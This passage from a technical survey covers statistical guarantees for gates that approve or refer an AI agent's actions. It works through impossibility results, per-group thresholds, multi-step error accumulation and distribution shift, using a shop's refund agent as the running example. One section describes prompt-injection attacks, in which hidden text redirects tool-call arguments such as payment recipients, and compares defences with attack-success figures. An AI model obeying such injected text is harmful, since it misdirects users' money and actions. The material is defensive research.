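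These theorems concern prediction sets, but they also apply to gates. A gate's decision can be treated as a prediction set that contains only "right" when the gate executes an action, and both "right" and "wrong" when it refers the action. The set misses the truth only if the gate executes a wrong action. If the gate must keep the chance of this below 5% in every situation, Vovk's theorem requires the set to contain "wrong" at least 95% of the time. So the gate can execute at most 5% of proposals on average, however good the agent is, and it could do as well by executing one proposal in twenty at random.

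A bound on the executed error rate in every situation is even harder to meet. In the imagined world, every action executed in the small region is wrong, so only a gate that blocks every action satisfies the bound everywhere.

The results apply only to guarantees that must hold for every possible distribution. The refund agent may have a low error probability on every refund it executes, but the shop can't prove this from labelled cases alone. The results also don't cover situations that recur exactly. If the gate used only a reason code and a price band, the shop could collect many cases of each combination and estimate its error rate. That would give the shop a guarantee for the combination as a whole, but individual refunds within it could still have different error probabilities.

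### Protecting every large group

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) studies a compromise, which is to protect every group above a certain size instead of every case. A simple way to do this, which always works, is to make the overall target strict enough. For example, if every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases must have a joint error rate of at most 5%, the operator can set the overall target at a tenth of 5%, or 0.5%. Even if all the errors fall in one such group, its rate will be at most 5%.

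Under conformal risk control, this would limit the shop's 1,000 cases to at most 4 executed errors, instead of the 49 allowed by an overall target of 5%. Threshold B would fail because it has 10. To protect groups as small as 2% of cases, the shop could allow no executed errors.

Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better, again assuming that situations do not repeat. "Every group" includes groups that nobody could name beforehand. In a large but finite pool of cases with no two situations alike, a list of the situations in which the gate executed a wrong action defines one such group. If this group makes up 1% of all cases, expanding it with other cases from the pool to 10% of the total gives it a joint error rate of 10%, twice the target. The gate can bring this down to 5% only by halving its overall rate to 0.5%, as the simple method requires. Procedures that sometimes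 act at random can trade off these rates slightly differently, but they have the same problem.

### Intervals for a refund's own error probability

A clerk might accept an interval that contains the error probability for 95% of refunds on average. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, showed that even this weak guarantee is mostly uninformative if it must hold for every distribution. At the second of the two imagined shops, each request's error probability equals its outcome, 0 for right and 1 for wrong. The clerk can't tell from the data which shop they work in, so the interval must contain the outcome itself at least 95% of the time.

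Barber also derived a minimum for the average length of such an interval. If every refund executed at threshold B had an error probability of exactly 2.5%, a 95% interval would have an average length of at least 25 percentage points, however many labelled cases the shop had. For an error probability of 10%, the minimum is 75 points.

The average length can't be less than 25 points because the labels can't rule out that about 5% of refunds have an error probability of 50% and the rest have none, which would also average 2.5%. An interval that starts at zero and has the same upper end for every refund must therefore reach 50%. Varying the upper end at random can at most halve the average length. The intervals become short only when errors are very rare. With an error probability of 0.1%, the minimum average length is one point.

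*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) extends the result to calibration. If the score is continuous, no two actions share a value, so the shop again sees only one outcome at each exact score. Platt scaling maps different scores to different probabilities, so it never pools cases. The paper proves that no one-to-one correction, including Platt scaling, can guarantee calibration for every distribution, even with unlimited data. Platt scaling can still work well, as it did for Alves and Vermeersch, but only where the fitted curve has roughly the right shape.

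Sorting the scores into a fixed number of bins does give a guarantee, because each bin contains many cases. However, the guarantee covers only a bin's average error rate, and the proposals in a bin may differ widely. If the shop splits its 1,000 proposals into ten equal bins, with edges chosen using other data, and allows a 5% chance that any of the ten bounds is wrong, a bin with 2 errors in 100 proposals gets an upper bound of about 9%.

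### Separate thresholds for groups named in advance

Operators can get useful guarantees if they first choose which groups to protect. The simplest approach is to sort cases into non-overlapping groups and run the threshold-setting procedure separately in each. Vovk proved that this works for conformal prediction, where it is also called Mondrian conformal prediction. A new case has to be exchangeable only with past cases from its own group. The group must be known before the gate acts, so the shop can group refunds by amount but not by whether the customer later complains.

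Each group needs its own data, so the minimum of 59 error-free executed cases for a 5% target applies to every group separately. If the shop wants large refunds and other refunds to both meet the target, it can give each group half the failure chance, which raises the minimum to 72 cases per group. With ten groups, the minimum is 104 cases each, or 1,040 in total. Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall below about 100 cases.

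In the example, only 20 large refunds pass threshold B for every 1,000 proposals, so a random sample would have to contain about 3,600 proposals to include 72 of them. Staff could collect 72 sooner by pulling old large refunds from the records and labelling only those. But a fifth of the large refunds that pass B are wrong, so the shop would need a much stricter threshold for this group. Fewer refunds would pass it, so staff would need still more past cases. Raising the common threshold might not work either, since Jones and colleagues found that this can hurt the worst group.

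For now, the shop would do better to refer every large refund for review. This adds 20 reviews per 1,000 proposals and leaves 380 executed refunds, with an upper bound of 3.1% on their error rate. The bound would still apply only to the average over those 380, so the error rate for a subgroup, such as refunds to recently changed accounts, could be higher.

### Separate error budgets for parts of a tool call

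The parts of a single action can also carry different risks. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies separate thresholds to the arguments of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and the body of an email. The paper addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. Text from these sources may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should never determine where a payment goes.

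Their method assigns each argument a role. "Target" covers recipients and accounts, for example, and other roles include credentials, commands and content. An argument counts as violated when untrusted text has changed it against the user's intention. The score compares the argument's similarity to the untrusted text with its similarity to the user's own request, and one minus this score can serve as the confidence score. For each role r with n_r labelled arguments, the operator chooses the most permissive threshold that satisfies

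(violated arguments let through + 1)/(n_r + 1) ≤ α(r)

This is the conformal risk control formula with a separate error budget α(r) for each role. If an argument fails its threshold, the system restores a trusted value where it has one, and otherwise stops or asks a person.

A single budget for all arguments can be met even when violations are common among the dangerous ones. Target arguments made up about 12% of the arguments in the experiments, so an overall budget of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of target arguments. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, a single threshold with a 10% budget kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked target argument.

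Rahman and colleagues compared defences on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

| Defence | Attacked runs in which a high-risk argument got through | Tasks completed if blocked calls are rejected | Tasks completed if trusted values are restored | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
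| One conformal threshold for all arguments | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed rule modelled on PACT, an earlier defence | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate conformal threshold for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The separate thresholds stopped every attack but also interfered with almost a third of harmless arguments. The PACT-style rule let few attacks through and allowed agents to complete many more tasks, but it offers no adjustable budget or statistical guarantee. The completion figures are estimates because the researchers did not let the agents continue after a block and find another way to finish.

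Using a separate threshold for each role gave much of the benefit, even without the conformal formula. On attacks and models unlike those in the calibration data, both fixed and conformal thresholds met a 2% budget in every condition when set separately for each role. A single conformal threshold for all arguments met it in only 57.5% of conditions.

Rare roles face the same data limits as rare customers. A 1% budget requires at least 99 labelled arguments, but the calibration sets contained between 0 and 22 credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The resulting guarantee covers the pool as a whole, so the violation rate for credentials could be much higher. The high-probability form of the guarantee would require about 300 credentials for a 1% budget. They had about 91 across all six models, enough for a budget of roughly 3%.

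The budget also limits a joint error rate, whose denominator includes arguments that nobody attacked. In the benchmarks, between 85% and 94% of target arguments were attacked. If only one in 200 were attacked in ordinary use, a gate that let every attack through would have a violation rate of 0.5% and still meet a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues point out that the rate depends on how often arguments are attacked, and they offer a version calibrated only on attacked arguments, which limits the share of attacks that get through. That version is probably better for an operator worried about attackers. Neither version covers choosing the wrong tool, omitting an action or making calls in the wrong order.

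For the refund agent, splitting by argument has an advantage over splitting by customer or amount, because every refund call includes an account and 1,000 labelled calls therefore provide 1,000 labelled accounts. The shop could set an error budget of 5% for the amount and 0.1% for the account if its labels record which argument was wrong. The 1,000 calls would be just enough to guarantee the 0.1% budget on average over calibration sets, provided that the gate let through no wrong account in those calls.

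### Overlapping groups

A single refund can be large, go to a new customer and involve a damaged parcel. Dividing cases into every combination of such features quickly leaves groups with almost no data. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a way to partly avoid the impossibility result by replacing the guarantee for every situation with one for chosen functions of the situation. These functions can mark overlapping groups.

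Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a practical method of this kind. It replaces the single cutoff with one that varies from case to case and is the sum of one number for each group the case belongs to. The cutoff for a large refund to a new customer is the number for large refunds plus the number for new customers. The method finds these numbers by quantile regression, which penalises cases above and below the cutoff at different rates. At the best fit, the penalties balance within every group, so a share α of each group lies above the cutoff, apart from cases exactly on it.

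The fit also includes the new case, with a trial value in place of its unknown outcome. Because the regression treats the new case like all the others, the balance holds for it too, on average. For prediction sets, this gives coverage of at least 1 − α in every chosen group, even when groups overlap. With the two-answer set of "right" and "wrong" described above, this guarantee bounds the joint error rate in each group, but not the executed error rate.

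With too little data, the method becomes overcautious. When the scores are continuous, the coverage in a group G can exceed the target by at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × share of cases in G)

With ten groups, 1,000 labelled cases and a group that makes up 5% of them, the excess is at most 20 percentage points, so the formula doesn't rule out sets that always contain every possible answer. With 10,000 cases, the limit falls to 2 points. Gibbs and colleagues also allow weightings of cases in place of groups, which can protect against some changes in the mix of requests after launch.

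This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound that holds with high probability for the calibration set actually used, but it needs far more labelled data. For a group that makes up 5% of cases, with 95% coverage and 95% confidence, one term of the bound falls to 2 percentage points only after about 7.9 million labelled cases. The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. Still, for a team with a few groups that don't overlap, a separate binomial test in each group will be more useful.

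### Multicalibration

The methods above set a threshold for one target. An operator who expects to change the target, or who shows the score to clerks as a probability, may prefer a score that is calibrated within every group. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this property in 2018 as multicalibration. If a score were perfectly multicalibrated, 90% of the refunds scored 0.9 would be right, both among large refunds and among refunds to new customers. A threshold of 0.95 would then keep the executed error rate at or below 5% in each group.

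Real scores have some multicalibration error ε. The usual measure multiplies each group's ECE by the group's share of all cases and takes the largest result. By the same reasoning as for the ordinary ECE, the executed error rate in a group is at most

(1 − t) + ε / (share of all proposals that are in the group and executed)

Large refunds executed at threshold B are 2% of all proposals, so an error of 0.01 could add 50 percentage points to their error rate. To limit the increase to 2 points, the shop would need an error of at most 0.0004.

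*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, ignoring logarithmic factors, ordinary calibration needs a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the target calibration error. Multicalibration needs 1/ε³ when the number of groups can grow as the error target gets stricter. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0004 would therefore take about 15,600 times as many cases for multicalibration, compared with 625 times for ordinary calibration. The best known methods for multicalibration also produce randomised scores, so two identical refunds could get different scores and be treated differently.

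For a fixed number of groups, 1/ε² is still enough. The paper's argument is to divide the cases by which groups they belong to and predict the average accuracy in each division. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 divisions, so the constant may be very large. This method also gives every refund in a division the same score, which discards any information about them in the original score. The shop could keep the original score's ranking by treating bands of that score as additional groups, but it would then have more divisions to fill with data.

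### Assuming that similar cases have similar error probabilities

An operator who wants something close to a per-decision guarantee has to assume that cases are related. The usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the situation changes the error probability only slightly, so nearby past cases provide evidence about the new one. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, explains that, under mild regularity conditions, prediction sets that are valid within small neighbourhoods become valid for individual cases as the data grow.

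The number of cases needed depends heavily on the number of features that describe a situation. According to Barber, if the error probability changes at a limited rate and there are d features, the average error of a nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of cases. Halving that error therefore takes 16 times as many cases with two features and 4,096 times as many with ten. Stronger smoothness assumptions reduce the ten-feature figure to 128, and fewer cases are also needed if they vary in only a few directions. The operator can use only a few features, but the estimate is then an average over refunds that may differ in the features left out.

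Neighbourhoods can also serve as groups, with no smoothness assumption. Barber and colleagues describe a procedure that looks at every sufficiently large neighbourhood containing the new case and applies the strictest cutoff among them. For round neighbourhoods, they show that this is efficient when d + 1 is much smaller than m × n/(log n)², where d is the number of features, n is the number of calibration cases and m is the smallest neighbourhood's share of cases. With 1,000 calibration cases and neighbourhoods of at least 10%, m × n/(log n)² is about 2, which is too small for even one feature. With 100,000 cases it is about 75. They leave open how to compute the cutoffs quickly.

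Lee and Ren relax the goal in another way, by controlling the root mean square of the error rate across neighbourhoods. This gives more weight to high error rates than an ordinary average does. If the root mean square is at most 5%, neighbourhoods with an error rate of 20% or more can account for at most one case in 16. An ordinary average of 5% would allow one in four. Their method requires no assumptions about the distribution, but it doesn't identify which neighbourhoods have high error rates.

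Smoothness is a risky assumption for an agent that applies rules. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, requests made on day 30 and day 31 may be otherwise almost identical, yet the agent may be right about one and wrong about the other. The shop knows about this deadline and can treat requests on either side of it as separate groups, but it can't do the same for an abrupt change in the agent's behaviour that nobody has noticed. If no labelled cases lie near that change, the estimates there will look as reliable as anywhere else.

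## Tasks made of many dependent steps

So far, the refund agent has made one decision per request. Suppose the shop now lets it handle whole returns, each taking 20 executed steps, such as finding the order, reading the warehouse record, working out the amount and making the payment. The gate checks every step, and 2.5% of the executed steps are wrong, the same rate as under threshold B.

### How step errors add up

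If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that a return contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.025)²⁰ = 39.7%

Even if errors at different steps are not independent, the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the chances at each step (the union bound), which here is 20 × 2.5% = 50%. The task failure rate would reach 50% if no return contained more than one error, but it would be only 2.5% if every step went wrong on the same 2.5% of returns.

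*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that 39.7% is a valid upper bound even if the steps aren't independent, as long as the error rate at each step is at most 2.5% among tasks with no earlier errors. A threshold set on individual steps doesn't guarantee this, because its 2.5% is an average over all tasks, including those that already contain an error.

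Multiplying calibrated scores can also give the wrong answer. In an example from Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, an agent takes two steps that each succeed half the time, and it gives both a score of 0.5. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and their product is 0.25. But if both outcomes depend on the same coin toss, both steps succeed half the time, and if the second succeeds only when the first fails, they never both succeed. For success probabilities p₁ and p₂ with correlation ρ,

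P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With more than two steps, even the correlations between all pairs don't determine the chance that every step is right.

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between errors in ALFWorld, the household simulation, where a planner can check whether a step has taken the agent further from its goal. For an agent built on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49.0% of runs would have no errors, but 62.2% had none. At 50 steps, the predicted figure was 13.9% and the actual figure was 27.4%. Errors were concentrated in fewer runs than independence would imply. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, also treats independent errors as a useful baseline but not an established law. It suggests that runs tend either to go well or to fail completely.

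When errors cluster, fewer tasks fail, but the failures may be worse. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong ID or a missing filter stays in an agent's working files, and later steps build on it and produce results that are consistent with each other but wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models also make more errors when the conversation contains their own earlier errors, and that prompting them to check their work doesn't fully fix this.

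The strict task failure rate also counts tasks in which the agent recovers from a wrong step, but there were few of these in ALFWorld. The Qwen agent succeeded in 10% of the runs that contained an error, compared with 51% of all its runs. For a Llama agent, the figures were 8% and 32%. Harder tasks probably explain part of the gap, since agents make more errors on them.

### Why steps are not separate calibration cases

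Steps within a task are not exchangeable, because each action changes what the agent sees next. If the refund agent opens the wrong order at step 2, it reads the wrong warehouse record at step 3. Changing the threshold also changes which steps a person corrects, and so which situations follow. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) calibrates a gate for handing single steps from a small model to a larger one. The paper states that it doesn't check exchangeability across steps and doesn't bound wrong handoffs.

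Whole tasks can still be exchangeable even when the steps within them depend strongly on each other. The number of independent calibration cases is then the number of tasks, so if the shop's 1,000 labelled proposals came from 200 five-step tasks, it would have 200 cases.

For a 5% target task failure rate, conformal risk control would allow at most 9 failed tasks out of 200, since (9 + 1)/201 is just under 5%. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability for the particular threshold installed would allow only 4. Threshold B would meet both limits if its 10 errors fell in two tasks, but neither if they fell in 10 different tasks.

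Correlation between steps in the same task reduces the evidence even for a team that cares only about the error rate per step. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, if each task has m steps and every pair of them has correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the number of labeled steps divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five steps per task and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 labeled steps provide about as much evidence as 455 independent ones.

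### Calibrating on the lowest-scoring step

KnowNo, the method introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), treats a whole task as one calibration case. At each step, Google's PaLM 2 language model proposes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". Each choice is labelled with a letter, and the model gives each letter a probability. Using letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on their length.

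The prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least q. If the set doesn't contain exactly one option, the robot shows it to a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if none is right.

To find q, Ren and colleagues take each past task, record the probability the model gave the correct option at every step, and keep only the lowest. A three-step task with probabilities of 0.93, 0.41 and 0.88 contributes 0.41. They then apply the conformal quantile rule to these lowest values.

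The lowest value in a task is at least q exactly when every value is at least q. The robot can therefore apply q at each step without knowing the later steps. If the lowest value is below q in at most 5% of tasks, then the right option is in the set at every step in at least 95% of tasks.

The robot's own errors could still lead it into situations that the calibration tasks never covered. Ren and colleagues address this by calibrating on tasks in which every earlier action was correct. As long as each prediction set contains the right option, the robot either carries out that option alone or gets it from the person, so the task stays on the correct path. The task can leave that path only when a set misses the right option. The calibration already counts that as a failure, so later steps don't affect the bound.

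The shop could adapt this to a gate with right-or-wrong labels. For each past return, it would record the highest confidence score of any wrong proposal, because the gate lets an error through exactly when its threshold is at or below that score. This requires returns in which staff corrected each wrong step before the agent continued. If the agent worked alone, its steps after the first error might be ones that a gated agent would never have taken.

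*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the same idea to a pipeline that finds names in text, links them to a database and assigns each a type. With a 90% target and a separate threshold for each stage, all three stages passed in 86.5% of cases. Dividing the error budget equally among the stages, as the union bound allows, raised this to 93.4%, and using one threshold based on the worst stage raised it to 96.4%. With six simulated stages, the rate for separate thresholds fell to about 53%, close to 0.9⁶. The scores measure the models' confidence in their own top answers, so these percentages show how often all stages passed their thresholds, not how often the pipeline was right.

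A shared threshold also has a drawback when confidence scores differ between kinds of step. If the agent is always less confident about amounts than about addresses, the amounts will determine the threshold for both.

### What KnowNo achieved and what it left open

Each of KnowNo's calibration sets had 400 scenarios. Labelling a set took about four hours for tasks with several steps and 1.5 hours for single-step tasks. Ren and colleagues allowed a 1% chance that the threshold would miss its target. For a 25% failure target, this means choosing q so that about 80 of the 400 calibration tasks fail, instead of the 100 that the marginal rule would allow.

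In the multi-step test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items to suit a simulated person whose preferences it only partly knew. In a single-step test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen handled ambiguous requests, such as to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there were two bowls and one was metal. "Plan success" means that the robot chose the right actions, and "task success" means that it also carried them out.

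| | Sorting food, several steps | Kitchen, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Plan success | 76% | 87% |
| Task success | 74% | 76% |
| Plan success if the robot never asks | 41% | 62% |
| Trials in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |
| Highest error rate the target permits in trials without help | 100% | 45% |

Plan success met the target in both tests, although the sorting test had only 50 trials, so its standard error is about six percentage points. But the robot sorted the food without help in only 8% of trials. If it had never asked for help, its plan would have failed in 59% of trials, so a perfect ranking could have met the 25% failure target with requests in only 34%. Some of the extra requests occurred because a single uncertain step is enough to require help.

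The guarantee doesn't bound the error rate among trials the robot handles without help, as the last row of the table shows. In the kitchen, up to 15% of all trials may fail, and the robot handled 33% alone. If every permitted failure happened in a trial without help, 45% of those trials (0.15 ÷ 0.33) would fail. In the sorting test, the permitted failures outnumber the trials without help, so all of those trials could fail. The actual rates were probably lower. In the kitchen, 13% of plans failed, so the error rate without help was at most 39%, and it was lower if some failures happened after a request for help.

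The result was more extreme with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that favoured the answers labelled D and E regardless of their content. KnowNo still reached 87% plan success in the kitchen scenarios because it asked for help in 86% of them. An 85% target allows failure in 15% of scenarios, so the guarantee would have held even if GPT-3.5 had been wrong in all of the 14% it handled alone.

KnowNo's guarantee also depends on everything around the language model:

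- The person must answer faithfully and correctly. If people misled the robot in a tenth of the sorting trials in which it asked, the failure rate could rise by about nine percentage points.
- The text given to the model must describe the objects in the scene correctly.
- The robot must be able to carry out the action it chose. In the kitchen, task success was 11 points below plan success and missed the 85% target.

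### Scoring a whole run

*ToolChain-CRC*, published in June 2026, is meant for agents that retrieve documents and call tools, which have no fixed list of options for KnowNo to use. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give each step a risk score, for example from a tool's error flag or a check that a retrieved passage supports the answer. Subtracting each risk from 1 gives a confidence score s for the step, and the score for the whole run is the product

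s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T

Multiplying the step scores doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because the product is only used to rank runs. The calibration uses audited outcomes, and a run counts as wrong if any of its steps failed the audit. Opoku and Banahene then apply conformal risk control with whole runs as cases, which bounds the share of all runs that are both accepted and wrong. However, the product tends to shrink as a task gets longer. Twenty steps scored 0.975 each give 0.60, and fifty give 0.28, so under a common threshold long tasks will be referred more often even when their steps are just as reliable.

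The method decides whether to accept a run and assigns zero loss to any run it stops. This works for an agent whose only effect is its final answer. But if the refund agent makes a wrong payment at step 12 and the method stops the run at step 15, the calibration records no error, even though the money has already been sent. An agent that acts before its final answer needs a loss that counts every executed error, including errors in runs the method later stops.

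Opoku and Banahene compared three calibration methods, each with an 8% target. After calibration, they made the tasks harder, with weaker retrieval and, in some tests, less reliable tools. The table gives the share of all runs that were accepted and wrong after this change.

| Test | Final answer only | Whole run, fixed threshold | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
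| Finding supporting passages | 31.7% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Question-answering agent | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Running agent with retrieval and a counting tool | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

Calibrating on the final answer missed the target error rate every time, because an agent can be confident in an answer based on the wrong passage. Calibrating on a score for the whole run worked much better, but in the last and most realistic test a fixed threshold still gave almost three times the permitted error rate. The full method kept the error rate below 8%. It gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones and makes an allowance when there are few such runs.

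It did so by stopping 86.4% of the runs. About 40% of the 13.6% it accepted were wrong (0.055 ÷ 0.136), so a user who received an answer would have had little reason to trust it. The conditions were severe, though, with retrieval failing in 91% of tasks.

After such a change, the guarantee is only approximate. It adds a term equal to the difference between current and past runs multiplied by an estimate of how quickly the failure rate changes with that difference. In a separate check on simulated tasks, the typical allowance for drift and limited data was 67.5 percentage points, which makes an 8% target almost meaningless. Opoku and Banahene present it as a warning signal, not a certificate. Their tests used simulations, public reading passages and simple scripted tools, but no commercial language model.

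### Many rounds but one action

Errors don't have to add up when a system takes many steps but acts only once. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) calibrate the combined output of a debate between language models instead of calibrating each model separately. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discuss a multiple-choice question for four rounds, and each states a probability for every option. The system averages these probabilities and uses the averages to build a conformal prediction set. Like KnowNo, it acts on its own only if the set contains exactly one option.

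Agreement among the models was a poor substitute for calibration. On 586 of 4,158 test questions (14.1%), the debate ended with all three models agreeing on a wrong answer. With a 5% error target, the system would have referred 81.9% of these to a reviewer because the final set contained more than one option. It would also have referred 31.9% of the questions on which the models agreed on the right answer. Simple thresholds on the averaged probabilities flagged 79 to 80% of the wrong agreements, so the conformal method's main advantages are its guarantee and the shortlist it gives the reviewer.

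That guarantee applies to the prediction set in a round chosen beforehand. It doesn't cover a system that acts in the first round with only one option left, because every round is another chance to drop the right answer. Wang and colleagues note this and don't claim coverage for early stopping. On law questions, a system that stopped this way acted alone only 6.2% of the time. Even if the guarantee had applied, it would have allowed errors on 5% of all questions, which is about 81% of the number the system answered alone. Among the answers settled before the last round, 90% were right, but there were only about 30 of them.

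KnowNo's method would close this gap. If the operator calibrated on the lowest averaged probability the right answer received in any of the four rounds, the right answer would stay in every round's set in at least 95% of cases, so the system could stop after any round. The sets would be larger, so the system would act alone less often.

Wang and colleagues handle early stopping differently, using local reliability bounds. In each round, they compute a lower bound on the probability that the current answer is right, and they divide the failure probability δ among the rounds so that all the bounds hold at once. The system acts in the first round where the bound reaches 1 − α. Because it acts at most once per question, the permitted error α doesn't grow with the number of rounds, however strongly the rounds depend on each other. The refund agent's 20 steps are different because each one can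 do harm when executed.

A guarantee on the final output may also leave out the hardest cases. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained to choose between a cheap model's answer, an expensive model's answer and another round, for up to four rounds. A final calibration on held-out questions sets the threshold. The guarantee counts a question as covered even if neither model produced the right answer in any round. If that happened on 20% of questions, a 10% error target would allow the final set to miss the right answer on up to 30%.

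### Long tasks with few labelled runs

A 5% target for whole tasks requires at least 59 error-free tasks. At 20 steps per task and two minutes per step, labelling them would take about 39 hours. A 1% target would require 299 tasks and about 200 hours.

Certifying individual steps instead of whole tasks doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Under the union bound, keeping the failure rate of a 20-step task to 5% requires a step error rate of at most 0.25%. Certifying that rate takes 1,197 error-free steps, or about 60 tasks' worth, assuming the steps are independent.

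The target may also be unachievable. If 15% of the agent's proposals are wrong, as in the shop's data, and the errors are independent, 96% of 20-step returns will contain at least one wrong proposal. To keep the task failure rate at 5%, the gate must stop the agent at least once in 91% of returns, even with a perfect ranking.

An operator who buys the stages of a pipeline from different suppliers may have to combine their separate guarantees. Li tried this with agents that classify network traffic and then name the type of attack. With enough audited cases, checking both stages together gave a failure bound 13.7% tighter than the union bound, which adds the stages' separate failure bounds. Combining the separate guarantees with a limit on how often both stages fail together gave a bound only 0.6% tighter than the union bound. With a smaller audit, checking both stages together gave a looser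 bound than the union bound, so auditing only a few complete runs may not help.

Checkpoints can limit the damage from errors. Suppose a person reviews each return after every five steps and finds and fixes 90% of the faulty segments. With independent errors at 2.5% per step, 11.9% of segments contain an error, and about 4.7% of returns end with one uncorrected. A single review at the end that was equally good at finding faulty returns would leave 4.0%. Checking earlier means the agent builds less work on a mistake, and a reviewer may find an error more easily in five steps than in twenty. But the low failure rate depends on the reviewer fixing 90% of faulty segments, which the gate's guarantee doesn't cover. The four segments of a return also aren't independent calibration cases, because they share a customer and an order.

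Asking the agent at a checkpoint whether it will succeed is less reliable. In ALFWorld, the Qwen agent's stated chance of success was 12 percentage points too low on average over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. The number of steps taken so far predicted success much better than the agent did, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533, because failing runs tend to run longer. Lin and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, on questions that require several searches. It was overconfident from the start and became more so later in the run, although they had only 13 late checkpoints. Operators who use such estimates should calibrate them separately for early and late checkpoints.

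The shop can save more labeling time if the payment is the only step in a return that it can't undo. It can then define an error as a wrong payment and put the strict gate there. Only one step per return would count, so errors would no longer add up over 20 steps. The shop could certify an error rate of at most 5% among executed payments with 59 error-free payments from separate returns, which staff could label in about two hours if each still took two minutes. They would have to check each payment against what the customer was owed, because if the agent opened the wrong order at step 2, its payment may match its own notes and still be wrong.

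## When the agent meets cases unlike the calibration set

Every guarantee so far assumes that the refunds arriving after launch are exchangeable with the labelled ones. In use, this assumption can fail in several ways:

- New kinds of request arrive. The shop starts selling gift cards, and none of the 1,000 labelled proposals concerned one.
- The mix of users changes. A holiday sale brings in more first-time customers, whose requests the agent handles less well.
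- The system itself changes. After a model update, a reworded prompt or a new version of the order database, the agent may propose a different refund for the same request, or the same refund with a different score.
- Users adapt to the gate. Customers notice which descriptions of a problem lead to an immediate refund and start using them, accurate or not.
- Attackers craft requests to mislead the agent or the score. They pick requests that pass, so the error rate of ordinary requests with the same score says little about theirs.

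A small share of unfamiliar requests can raise the error rate a lot. Suppose the shop uses threshold B, and 5% of requests come to involve gift cards. These requests always pass the threshold, and the agent gets 60% of them wrong.

| Per 1,000 requests | Executed | Wrong refunds executed | Executed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 familiar requests | 380 | 9.5 | 2.5% |
| 50 gift card requests | 50 | 30 | 60% |
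| Total | 430 | 39.5 | 9.2% |

The executed error rate rises from 2.5% to 9.2%, more than twice the 4.2% that the shop had certified with 95% confidence. Gift cards would push it above 5% even if they made up only 1.8% of requests. The joint error rate rises from 1.0% to about 4.0%, so it would still be within a finance department's 5% limit.

### How much of a guarantee survives

If the new cases are similar enough to the old ones, part of the guarantee remains. The usual measure of similarity is the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any one event. "Executed and wrong" is such an event, so for a fixed threshold

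new joint error rate ≤ old joint error rate + d

Rahman and colleagues prove this for each role in their tool calls. In the gift card example, 95% of the traffic is unchanged, so d is at most 5% and the joint error rate is at most 6%. Dividing by the new action rate of 43% limits the executed error rate to 14%. The actual rates are lower because the agent gets some gift cards right.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) replaces d with the largest increase in the joint error rate at any threshold. This increase is never more than d and can be much smaller. If an update makes the agent more accurate at every threshold, the increase is zero, even if the new cases look very different. The resulting bound, like the one from conformal risk control, holds on average over calibration sets.

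Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, cover the more general situation in which every calibration case may come from a different distribution. The operator gives each past case a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the new case gets a weight of 1. The coverage of the prediction sets then falls short of its target by at most

Σ w̃ᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ)

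Here w̃ᵢ is case i's share of the total weight, Z is the whole sequence of cases, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change the sequence's distribution, so the loss is zero. If they are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between case i and the new one. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies the same idea to conformal risk control.

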